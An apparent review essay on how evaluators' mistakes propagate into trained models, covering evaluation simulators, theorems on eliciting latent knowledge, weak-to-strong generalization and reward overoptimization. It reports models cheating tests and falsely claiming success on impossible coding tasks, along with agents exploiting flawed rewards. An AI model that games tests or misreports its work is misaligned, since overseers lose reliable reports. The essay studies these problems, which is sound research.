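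They do, however, propose changing how much of a judgement the training signal records. If training rewards a model for matching people's exact answers, any arbitrary preference about wording helps the simulator. Their alternative is more forgiving:

1. For each answer, generate an alternative.
2. Ask an evaluator whether the original answer is unambiguously worse.
3. Penalise the original answer only if the evaluator is confident that it is.

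An honest answer should then rarely be penalized, and a simulator gains nothing by predicting people's quirks. It still gains by predicting any mistake that evaluators make confidently.

The premise that some judgements are wrong can be challenged in a similar way, since trainers can limit themselves to questions that people answer with near certainty. Christiano and colleagues think that realistic levels of care may achieve an error rate of one in a billion. They would also train an AI critic to point out how a judgement might be mistaken, and let evaluators abstain whenever it raised a serious doubt. False alarms, which were a drawback of OpenAI's critics, would do less harm here, because trainers would only lose a label when a false alarm led an evaluator to abstain.

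It would be very hard to confirm that the error rate was so low. Someone who checked three billion randomly chosen labels and found no mistakes could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a billion were wrong, but only if the checking method never missed a mistake. Asking only for confident judgements removes only the errors that evaluators suspect. Errors from a shared misconception would remain, because evaluators are sure of it. A critic might catch the misconception. Christiano and colleagues consider this relatively easy for an AI that can predict both the facts and people's judgements, since it must have a fairly clear model of how people reason. But developers would still have to train the critic to reveal such mistakes, and evaluators would have to recognise a good objection.

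These replies are most convincing when a fact is hidden but the criterion is clear. Everyone understands what it means for a camera to show a false picture, so trainers can set up many simple cases and know the answers. They would find it much harder to collect thousands of research directions that people could classify as promising or unpromising with near certainty. Any they did find would probably be too obvious to teach a model much about the difficult ones.

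A mistake helps a simulator only if the learner can predict the mistake from its inputs. If evaluators make more mistakes late at night, a learner that never sees the time of day can only treat the extra errors as noise. Developers could therefore withhold some information about evaluators and their working conditions. This would not have helped with the robot hand, because that mistake depended on the hand's position, which was part of the behaviour being judged. A misconception that all evaluators share is even easier to predict, because the learner does not need to know who gave the label.

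If only a few mistakes separate an honest reporter from a simulator, an algorithm might be able to find them. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for labels that have an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers in confusing situations, then discarding them or judging them again more carefully. This suits data with only a handful of mistakes. If there were 500 mistakes of the same kind, removing one would probably change little, because the other 499 would have the same effect on training.

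A learner might also be too weak to represent the cause of a mistake, particularly if the model is small or the psychological cause is obscure. But many mistakes depend on simple cues. A reward model could learn to favour fluent prose, for instance, without representing why people trust it. Large language models can also describe many common human errors when asked. They could therefore learn to simulate the evaluator, but this ability doesn't make that likely, because a model may not use its information about an error to choose an answer.

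Christiano and colleagues treat flawed labels as a secondary problem, partly because they see many promising ways to remove or tolerate them, and partly because a simulator could emerge even from perfect data. They also argue that researchers first need to know how large a margin of error a good inductive bias would provide. Yudkowsky gives data quality more weight because he expects systematic rating errors to be lethal. Which problem deserves priority depends partly on the task. If evaluators can answer many representative questions almost perfectly, inductive bias is the bigger worry. If the task is hard to supervise and no such set of questions is available, the evaluators' mistakes may determine what the model learns.

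### Two theorems about evaluators

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn parts of this argument into theorems. They describe the learner's environment with a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows show what influences what and special nodes represent the agent's decisions and rewards. For a single question, four variables matter:

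- Y is the true answer.
- D is the answer that the agent gives.
- E is the answer that the evaluator judges correct.
- U is the reward, which is 1 if D equals E and 0 otherwise.

The reward cannot depend on Y directly, because developers cannot base feedback on something they do not observe. The evaluator may be a person or an automatic mechanism. The theorems also distinguish the training distributions (the kinds of situation that the training data cover) from others that the agent may meet later.

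An answer is honest if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model of the world, and truthful if it is correct. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate. When the linesmen are wrong and the referee repeats their call, the referee is honest but not truthful.

An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward on each of them. An evaluation simulator always gives the answer it expects the evaluator to judge correct. An evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for some question in training, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth, given what the agent observes. Roughly, this means the evaluator is wrong more often than right on that kind of question. Evaluators who mislabel one dim clip in five do not make a learnable mistake in this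 sense, even though a model could predict that their labels for dim clips are less reliable.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. To see how the first theorem applies, suppose the engineer nearly always approves programs with a certain timing fault, and the training data include such programs. The theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. The proof runs as follows:

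1. For a program with the timing fault, the most probable truth is "incorrect", but the engineer's most probable verdict is "correct".
2. The expected reward for an answer is the probability that the engineer's verdict will match it. "Correct" therefore earns more than "incorrect".
3. A robustly capable agent always earns the highest possible expected reward, so it answers "correct".
4. The agent nevertheless believes that the program is incorrect, so its answer is dishonest.

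The fourth step relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the paper's authors. They proved that an agent which performs well enough under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of it. Their result covers almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the state of the world and the agent's decision affects only its own reward. The proof by Friedl and colleagues also requires that the agent's observations determine the truth, a condition missing from their statement of the theorem. If the code alone did not reveal whether the fault was present, the agent might repeat the engineer's verdict in good faith.

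The first three steps follow almost entirely from the definition of a capable agent. A robustly capable agent earns as much reward as possible, and the reward is for matching the evaluator, so the agent must match the evaluator wherever it can. Suppose the engineer is predictably wrong about 0.5% of the programs. An agent that always told the truth would earn 99.5% of the available reward, but it would not count as robustly capable, however much it knew about code. The claim that training favours the better fit is therefore part of the definition, and the theorem gives no evidence that a real training run would produce an agent that earns the remaining 0.5%.

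The fourth step is more informative because it implies that the agent gives the wrong answer while representing the right one. But the theorem determines the agent's answers only in the situations for which the agent is optimal. If those are just the training situations, an agent that is honest except about timing faults would satisfy the theorem as well as a full simulator would.

The second theorem concerns perfect training labels, as in the paper's own version of the code example. The engineer labels every program correctly, because the training data leave out adversarial programs whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to detect. The theorem has three conditions:

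- Training rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess, and that guess is never wrong during training.
- The evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data.
- The training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training.

Under these conditions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues prove this by comparing the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. The two goals reward exactly the same behaviour throughout training, so an agent that tries to match the evaluator does perfectly there, and the strategy may produce any agent that does. When this agent meets the subtle faults, it approves them as the engineer would.

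A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, training may produce either. The theorem's conclusion is therefore a possibility that the developers have not ruled out, and the theorem does not give its probability. It would hold whether half of all training runs produced simulators or none did, as long as the developers could not tell in advance. The paper's title is stronger than this result, since the theorem rules out certainty about success for one class of strategies but leaves open whether some of them usually succeed.

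It also does not apply to a strategy that developers know to favour honest agents. Researchers looking for a helpful inductive bias are trying to find such a strategy. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings. Such feedback could distinguish two agents that behave identically in training.

When a task is hard to supervise, developers may not know which of the two theorems applies. The first requires that the training data contain learnable mistakes, and the second requires that they contain none. Comparing evaluators' labels cannot reveal a mistake that all the evaluators share.

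## Whether stronger models copy or correct their supervisors' errors

If training always produced the closest fit to the labels, a capable model would make every mistake its evaluators predictably make. Researchers have tested this by having one language model supervise a stronger one. The stronger model usually becomes more accurate than its supervisor, but it also repeats many of the supervisor's mistakes. How many it repeats depends largely on how easily it can predict them and how long it trains.

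### A weak model in the evaluator's place

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They put a small language model in the person's place and a large one in the learner's. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. For each task, the researchers trained three models:

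1. The weak supervisor was a small model trained on correct labels. It then labelled a fresh set of examples, mistakes included.
2. The strong student was a large model trained on the supervisor's labels.
3. The strong ceiling was the same large model trained on correct labels, as an estimate of what the student could have achieved.

They summarised the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

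PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Trend as the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
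| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. EleutherAI later found consistent gains on 21 language datasets with openly available models. But the preference task, the closest to training on human feedback, had the poorest results. That task also uses people's own choices as the "correct" labels, so it measures how well a large model recovers human judgement from a small model's imitation of it, and cannot show whether models correct human mistakes.

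Burns and colleagues then changed the training target to a blend of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer, so that the student could confidently disagree with the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the models were close in size. It also used the fact that each answer was correct about half the time, which developers may not know about a new task. EleutherAI tried several modifications, and only a version of this one showed possible signs of a consistent benefit. More recently, Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision as an open problem for testing a team of automated AI researchers.

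### The dispute over agreement

The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some mistakes. Wentworth and Turner, who had argued over the label-noise experiments, also disagreed about how much copying this involved. Wentworth read rough values off the published graphs for the language tasks:

| | Share of questions | Student agrees with supervisor | Questions the student gets wrong |
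|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| Supervisor wrong | 40% | 70% | 28% |

On these figures, the student gets 34% of the questions wrong, and on 28% of all questions it gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor. Wentworth attributed all of this overlap to the student learning to predict the supervisor's errors, and concluded that this was already the main limit on the student's accuracy.

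Another commenter objected that the student would have got some of those questions wrong anyway. The questions had only two possible answers, so any two models that are both wrong agree. All 28 points would be copying only if a student trained on correct labels answered every one of those questions correctly. That is unlikely, because some questions are hard for any model, and these models had the same general architecture and pretraining data. A student about the same size as the supervisor would be close to a second supervisor if trained on correct labels, so weak labels can explain almost none of the overlap in that case.

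The ceiling's accuracy gives a rough range for how much shared difficulty could explain. On a subset of the language tasks, models trained on correct labels were right 82% of the time on average. Suppose the ceiling in Wentworth's example is right 80% of the time. If all its errors fall on questions that the supervisor also gets wrong, shared difficulty could explain 20 of the 28 points, leaving 8 unexplained. If its errors are spread evenly over all the questions, shared difficulty could explain only 8 points, leaving 20. The agreement figures are compatible with both cases.

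Turner replied that agreement with the supervisor's mistakes fell as students grew, so larger models were not increasingly learning those errors. Burns and colleagues had found this surprising, since larger students have more capacity to imitate. But a larger model also makes fewer mistakes independently, so agreement can fall even if the amount of copying stays the same. Suppose a student copies the supervisor on 40% of the mislabelled questions and uses its own judgement on the rest. If that judgement is wrong half the time, the student agrees with 70% of the supervisor's mistakes. If a larger student copies just as often but its own judgement is wrong only 20% of the time, agreement falls to 52%.

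Larger students agreed less with their supervisors on both chess and the language tasks. But they recovered a smaller share of the performance gap in chess and a larger share on the language tasks. A student can therefore agree less with its supervisor while leaving more of its own ability unused.

To separate copying from shared difficulty, researchers could train three versions of the same strong model: one on correct labels, one on the supervisor's labels, and one on labels with the same number of errors placed at random. They would then test all three on new questions that the supervisor gets wrong. The first version's error rate would show how hard those questions are for the model. The third version's extra errors would show the general effect of training on unreliable labels. If the second version made more errors than the third, the difference would be due to copying.

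Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, made part of this comparison, with 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. They split the students' results by whether the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels were right. They also measured how similar two models' mistakes are after allowing for chance. For questions with two answers, a simple version of the measure is

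k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Wentworth's example, the student is right 66% of the time and agrees with the supervisor on 82% of questions. Two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree on about 53%, so k is about 0.62. The student's and supervisor's mistakes therefore overlap far more than chance would predict. To find out why, one would also need k for the supervisor and the ceiling, since a similar value would suggest that the models find the same questions hard.

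Goel and colleagues found that student models gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. They interpret this as a sign that the two models know different things and that the student benefits from combining their knowledge. On this view, a weaker supervisor's labels can contain useful knowledge as well as errors, and a student that ignored its supervisor would lose that knowledge.

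### Errors that are easy to predict

An appendix to the 2023 paper has clearer evidence of copying, because the researchers controlled the mistakes. In the first experiment, they trained simple classifiers to answer science questions using a language model's internal features. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right. When the researchers instead trained the student on labels with the same number of errors placed at random, it became substantially more accurate than the labels.

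They also combined the two, adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been without the random errors. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theory of label noise predicts.

In the second experiment, Burns and colleagues returned to full language models and changed which labels were wrong while keeping the overall error rate fixed. For example, they reversed the labels of the longest questions. Students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors, which they typically picked up only after improving for a while. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. Shared difficulty is a poor explanation for this result, because a strong model is unlikely to find long questions so hard that it gets nearly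 all of them wrong on its own.

In the third experiment, every question included a sentence that stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. Average PGR with ordinary training fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the blended target it fell from about 80% to about 5%, although results varied widely. This is an extreme test, since the student could read the label directly from the question. But something similar can happen when users state their opinion before asking a chatbot for feedback. If evaluators tend to approve answers that agree with the user, the opinion in the prompt helps predict approval.

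These experiments show that a strong model can copy its supervisor's mistakes when they follow a pattern that is easy to learn. The errors of small language models seem harder for larger models to imitate, which may be one reason the main results were better.

### Early correction and later copying

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a student would reproduce its supervisor's labels exactly and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues trained on limited data, usually for only a few passes, but when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell during the first pass. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on the preference task. However, finding the peak required correct labels, which aren't available for tasks that are hard to supervise.

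Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed how a student can improve first and deteriorate later. In their simplified image task, some features are easy to learn and others hard. A dog's face might be an easy feature and its tail a hard one. The weak supervisor can learn only the easy features, so it guesses when a picture shows only a tail. The strong student improves on it in three steps:

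1. The supervisor correctly labels pictures that show a face, including those that also show a tail.
2. The student learns from the pictures with both features that tails go with dogs.
3. It then recognises dogs from their tails alone, even though the supervisor guessed on those pictures.

With plenty of data, the student reached almost zero error on new pictures while still disagreeing with some of its training labels. When the researchers kept training until it matched every label, its error on new pictures rose to about the supervisor's level. With less data, the student could sometimes match every label without much harm, but below a certain amount, matching them all became harmful.

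The initial correction depends on the kind of mistake the supervisor makes. A supervisor that guesses on tail-only pictures is right half the time, so its labels don't systematically link tails to the wrong animal. Evaluators who share a misconception would consistently label tails as the wrong animal, and the student would be much less likely to correct the error.

In other theories, too, something keeps the student from fitting every label. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations into three kinds: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training is more strongly regularised (restrained from fitting every detail), or its training stops early. The paper adds that the number of labels can also limit the student. In one of its settings, a linear student trained on m labelled examples can adjust in only m independent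 directions, too few to reproduce the teacher exactly.

The improvement can be large under the right conditions. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studied simple two-layer networks in which wider models are stronger. In the most favourable case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. The gain can be smaller or disappear if training stops at a different point or the target is more complicated.

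A post from November 2025, also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, argues that a very strong student should eventually learn a very weak teacher's errors, because no such limit would then protect it. This agrees with the earlier point about description length, that a learner gains more by modelling predictable mistakes when the dataset is larger. But more data can still help a student that cannot represent a mistake at all, because the extra labels help it learn the rest of the task.

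### Misleading cues and inherited errors

Supervisors often rely on cues that usually accompany the right answer. A supervisor that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may judge the animal partly by its background. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) examined what a stronger student learns from such a supervisor. They varied the share of unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, in the supervisor's training data and in the examples it labelled for the student.

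The theory predicts that a student with enough labels always outperforms its supervisor when unusual examples make up the same share of the student's data as of the supervisor's training data. When the shares differ, the student may fail to do so even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. For example, if 5% of the supervisor's examples are unusual, raising the student's share from 15% to 45% increases the difference from 10 to 40 percentage points, which makes its square 16 times as large. Experiments on real classification tasks supported the theory.

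Developers often add unusual cases to training data so that a model stops relying on a cue. The student may benefit less from many such cases if the supervisor labelling them has seen few. The same problem could arise if human evaluators learned to judge code written by people and then had to label unfamiliar kinds of code written by AI agents, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

A supervisor's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, divide a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part that it cannot, which it filters out. In their main case, for squared error,

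supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + error the student would make with correct labels

The student therefore improves on its supervisor only when the part of the supervisor's error that it filters out is larger than the error it would make anyway. Suppose the student would make an error of 1 anyway. If supervisor A has an error of 5 and the student inherits 4 of it, the student's total error is also 5. If supervisor B has an error of 8 and the student inherits only 1 of it, the student's total error is 2, so B produces a better student than A despite being less accurate.

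Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data cannot always reveal which supervisor to choose. They construct two situations in which everything visible without correct labels is the same but the best supervisor differs. Correct labels can identify the best supervisor, if someone can supply them. Few may be needed, because they only have to resolve the remaining uncertainty about the supervisors. The results apply only to students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, and all the experiments used artificial data.

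For human feedback, this suggests that an evaluator's error rate matters less than whether a model can represent the pattern behind the errors. A simple student doesn't copy errors whose pattern it can't represent. A large language model can probably represent many human habits, so it may have little of this protection.

### What pretraining makes easy to learn

Burns and colleagues expect strong models to correct their supervisors' errors because pretraining has already taught the models much of what they need. A model that can write complicated code should also represent whether code does what a user asked. Labels then only have to elicit a concept the model already has, and even flawed labels may do that. By contrast, the model would have to learn a small supervisor's odd mistakes from the labels.

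In one experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the correct answers to language tasks. Its accuracy rose from 72% on the original student model to 78% after the student was trained on weak labels, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to detect inside the model. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the student represented some correct answers that it did not give.

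To address the objection that these language models had seen human answers to similar questions during pretraining, the researchers used image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. A weak classifier that was right 56.6% of the time supervised a student that reached 64.2%. The student would have reached 74.9% with correct labels, so it closed about 42% of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and that figure. Useful concepts can therefore help a student correct its supervisor even if it has never seen anyone apply the labels.

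Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of versions of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions failed to outperform their supervisors. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on, and models did better when they represented concepts in a simple linear form. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if labels mainly point to concepts the model already has.

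Their theory also shows where the benefit ends. Let d be the distance between the student and the correct solution, μ the strength with which the task pulls the student towards that solution, and φ the largest bias that the supervisor's labels can add. Close enough to the correct solution, the pull towards it is at least

μd² − φd

This is positive only when d is greater than φ/μ. Training is therefore guaranteed to bring the student closer until it is about φ/μ away. After that, the supervisor's bias may cancel further progress. Pretraining matters because it places the student close enough for the guarantee to apply. In this model, a student that starts from random settings learns almost nothing even from correct labels. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other theories show gains without pretraining, under particular assumptions.

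Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a compatible conclusion using a different model, in which the student learns easy features of the task from its teacher and uses its own pretraining for hard features that the teacher cannot capture.

However, language models also learn about human error in pretraining, because the text they train on contains many misconceptions. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. The researchers had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the scores are weak evidence of how truthful models were in general. But the result showed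 that getting better at predicting human text could make a model repeat more human falsehoods.

Code models behaved similarly. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reported that the model wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt asked for correct code. The gap between results with and without the bugs grew with model size. A larger model is better at recognising what kind of programmer wrote the existing code, so it is better at continuing in the same way.

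Later training changed much of this. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before it was trained on human feedback, and improved greatly afterwards. Coding models now routinely repair faults in existing software, as their rising SWE-bench scores indicate, although some of those passes are undeserved. These improvements show that models need not imitate human mistakes, but they came on tasks where raters could look up the truth or programs could run tests. Feedback from people who share a misconception would not correct it, and might make the model more likely to repeat it.

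Pretraining can therefore help a model learn either the intended concept or the evaluator's mistaken version of it. Which one the model favours probably depends on how often the labels distinguish them and which is easier to learn given what the model already represents.

### Where weak models differ from people

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiments may be too optimistic. Large language models have learned much more about people than about the mistakes of small language models, so a human evaluator may be easier to imitate than a small model. Pretraining data may also include human answers to the tasks, but it won't include answers to questions beyond human ability.

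Small models' labels also indicate uncertainty in a way that people's often do not. On the language and preference tasks, the supervisors' labels were probabilities, and Burns and colleagues found that the supervisors' confidence was typically a good guide to their accuracy. A student could therefore learn less from a label at 55% than from one at 95%. People with a misconception, however, may be just as confident when they are wrong.

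The experiments may be too pessimistic because the supervisor and student came from the same family of models, so they probably had similar gaps in their knowledge. People's knowledge differs more from a language model's, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest that such differences help a student to improve on its supervisor. For example, a programmer may miss a bug that a model can see, but know what the customer wants.

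Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having primary-school pupils supervise strong models. This would test how models respond to real human mistakes, and adults could still check the answers. But it would cover only mistakes that adults can recognise.

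## How errors grow as models become more capable

In the weak-to-strong experiments, stronger students often ignored some of their supervisors' mistakes, so a more capable model does not always make errors worse. Many researchers nevertheless expect errors in human feedback to become a bigger problem as models improve. They may have any of four claims in mind:

- Evaluators make more mistakes on harder tasks.
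- A stronger search finds more of the outputs that evaluators wrongly approve.
- A better model predicts its evaluators more accurately, mistakes included.
- The same mistake does more harm when the model can do more.

People often run these together, but each can be true while the other three are false.

| Claim | A case where only this claim applies |
|---|---|
| Harder tasks | A developer gives an unchanged model harder problems. It makes one attempt at each, as before, but reviewers misjudge more of them. |
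| Stronger search | A program keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 random answers instead of 10. The questions are the same, and the program has no model of the evaluator. |
| Better prediction | A model gets better at forecasting which wrong answers reviewers will approve. Its developers use the forecasts only to choose answers for a second review. |
| Greater harm | A company lets a coding assistant install its own changes. Reviewers still miss one faulty change in a hundred, but faulty changes now reach customers. |

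Better prediction actually reduces errors in this example, because nobody rewards the model for winning approval.

### Hard and impossible tasks

As models improve, people give them longer and harder work. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that human evaluation gets more expensive as models' written reasoning gets longer, and that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors once a task approaches or exceeds expert difficulty. Mistakes may not always become more frequent, however. In FrontierMath, for example, the hardest problems were no more likely to contain errors than the others.

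The share of approved work that is wrong can rise sharply even if evaluators get no worse. Suppose an evaluator approves every correct attempt, plus wrong but convincing ones that make up 1% of all attempts.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 60% | 2% |
| Wrong attempts that the evaluator approves | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong attempts that the evaluator rejects | 39% | 97% |
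| Share of approved work that is wrong | 1.6% | 33% |

On the harder task, the evaluator approves three of every hundred attempts, and one of those three is wrong. This happens even though the evaluator catches 99% of wrong attempts, compared with 97.5% on the easier task. If the harder work misled the evaluator more often, so that 3% of attempts were wrong but convincing, 60% of the approved work would be wrong.

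Greater capability can also reduce these errors. If a better model raised the share of correct attempts at the harder task from 2% to 60%, and its convincing mistakes stayed just as common, the share of approved work that is wrong would fall from 33% to 1.6%. The error rate in approved work therefore depends partly on whether people give models harder tasks faster than the models improve.

Impossible tasks are the extreme case, because no attempt is correct and every approval is a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues quote figures that developers published in 2026 for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures count different behaviours, so they can't be used to compare the models' honesty, and they don't measure how many people would have believed the models.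 A reviewer who knows that a task is impossible will reject any claim of success, but one who doesn't know may prefer a convincing claim to an honest report of failure. Training on that preference would reward the false claim.

Bowkis and colleagues say that cheating and overselling appear to get worse on harder tasks, but that many of these errors are still relatively easy to catch.

### Searching for the highest score

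Suppose one attempt in 1,000 would fool the evaluator. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts would do so is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 1% for ten attempts and 63% for 1,000, although neither the task nor the evaluator has changed.

Whether more attempts lead to more errors depends on how the system chooses its final output. If the evaluator can only approve or reject, and the system submits attempts until one passes, a longer search doesn't change the share of approved work that is wrong. The error rate does rise if the system keeps the attempt with the highest score and a convincing mistake scores higher than correct work. If one attempt in 1,000 is a convincing mistake, the final output is wrong 1% of the time with ten attempts and 63% of the time with 1,000.

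Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimises against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people:

1. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models to predict those choices.
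3. They optimised a language model against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, a method called best-of-n.
4. They tracked how the gold model scored the results.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point. Their measure, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score R followed

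R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α reflects the early benefit of optimisation, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's faults erode that benefit. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the score would peak at d = 2, or about 150 attempts per answer, and return to its starting level at d = 4, or about 24 million attempts. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 attempts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

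Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the eventual fall in gold score to unusual outputs, on which the proxy's predictions fail. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers that are far too long. Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would still bring half a point of gold score on average.

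Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The larger model began with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. But both models reached their highest gold score at almost the same distance from their starting points, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable model necessarily exploits an evaluator more. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively.

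*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using another language model as the judge. When the judge answered immediately, larger models reached higher quality. When it reasoned first, the 8-billion model reached the highest peak quality but began to decline at about step 130 of training. The 4-billion model began to decline at step 320, and the two smaller models near the end. The paper says that larger models may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that its results don't identify the mechanism. These findings don't directly contradict the 2022 result, which compared models at equal distances from their starting points, because the 8-billion model may have moved further than the others by step 130.

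Preference data also limits how much optimisation can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation adds little and risks making the results worse. More data helps only slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 25%. In their theory, random noise in the comparisons changes the size of the gain but not the form of the law. The law also fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies.

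Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. In those experiments, models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, so greater capacity offered some protection.

These experiments measure how far a score departs from the judgement of a gold model or another AI evaluator. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out mistakes by human labellers, such as those who approved the robot hand. If the gold model shared a human misconception, optimisation could make the outputs worse while both the proxy and gold scores kept rising.

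Evaluators' mistakes can also misdirect a search that doesn't change the model itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites instructions and another scores the results. Wahi reports that the search moved towards the judge's errors instead of averaging them out. This is one engineer's account of systems in use, not a controlled comparison.

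### More capable agents with flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the agent's capability directly. They built four simulated environments and wrote nine flawed reward functions, each paired with a true reward that the agent never saw. They then trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

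In one environment, an agent controlled a car joining a busy road. The true objective included keeping the average journey short, but the flawed reward measured average speed instead. Smaller networks merged the car, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road, so traffic on the main road kept moving quickly but the car's passengers were stuck.

Five of the nine flawed rewards led to behaviour that scored badly on the true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size. A developer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. A general check of the reward would not have helped much either, because the flawed and true rewards were strongly positively correlated in most cases.

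A more capable model can do better even under a flawed reward when doing the task well is also the best way to raise that reward. In the video game River Raid, the true reward was the game score, but one flawed reward encouraged the agent to keep its plane alive for as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their game scores improved. Another flawed reward for the same game barely penalised jerky flying. Larger networks did no harm there, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward. Capability is therefore not a single quantity, since network size and training time can have different effects.

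Pan and colleagues wrote their flawed rewards by hand, so their agents did not learn from mistaken human feedback. The comparison with human feedback holds only where an evaluator's mistakes give the agent a similarly consistent incentive.

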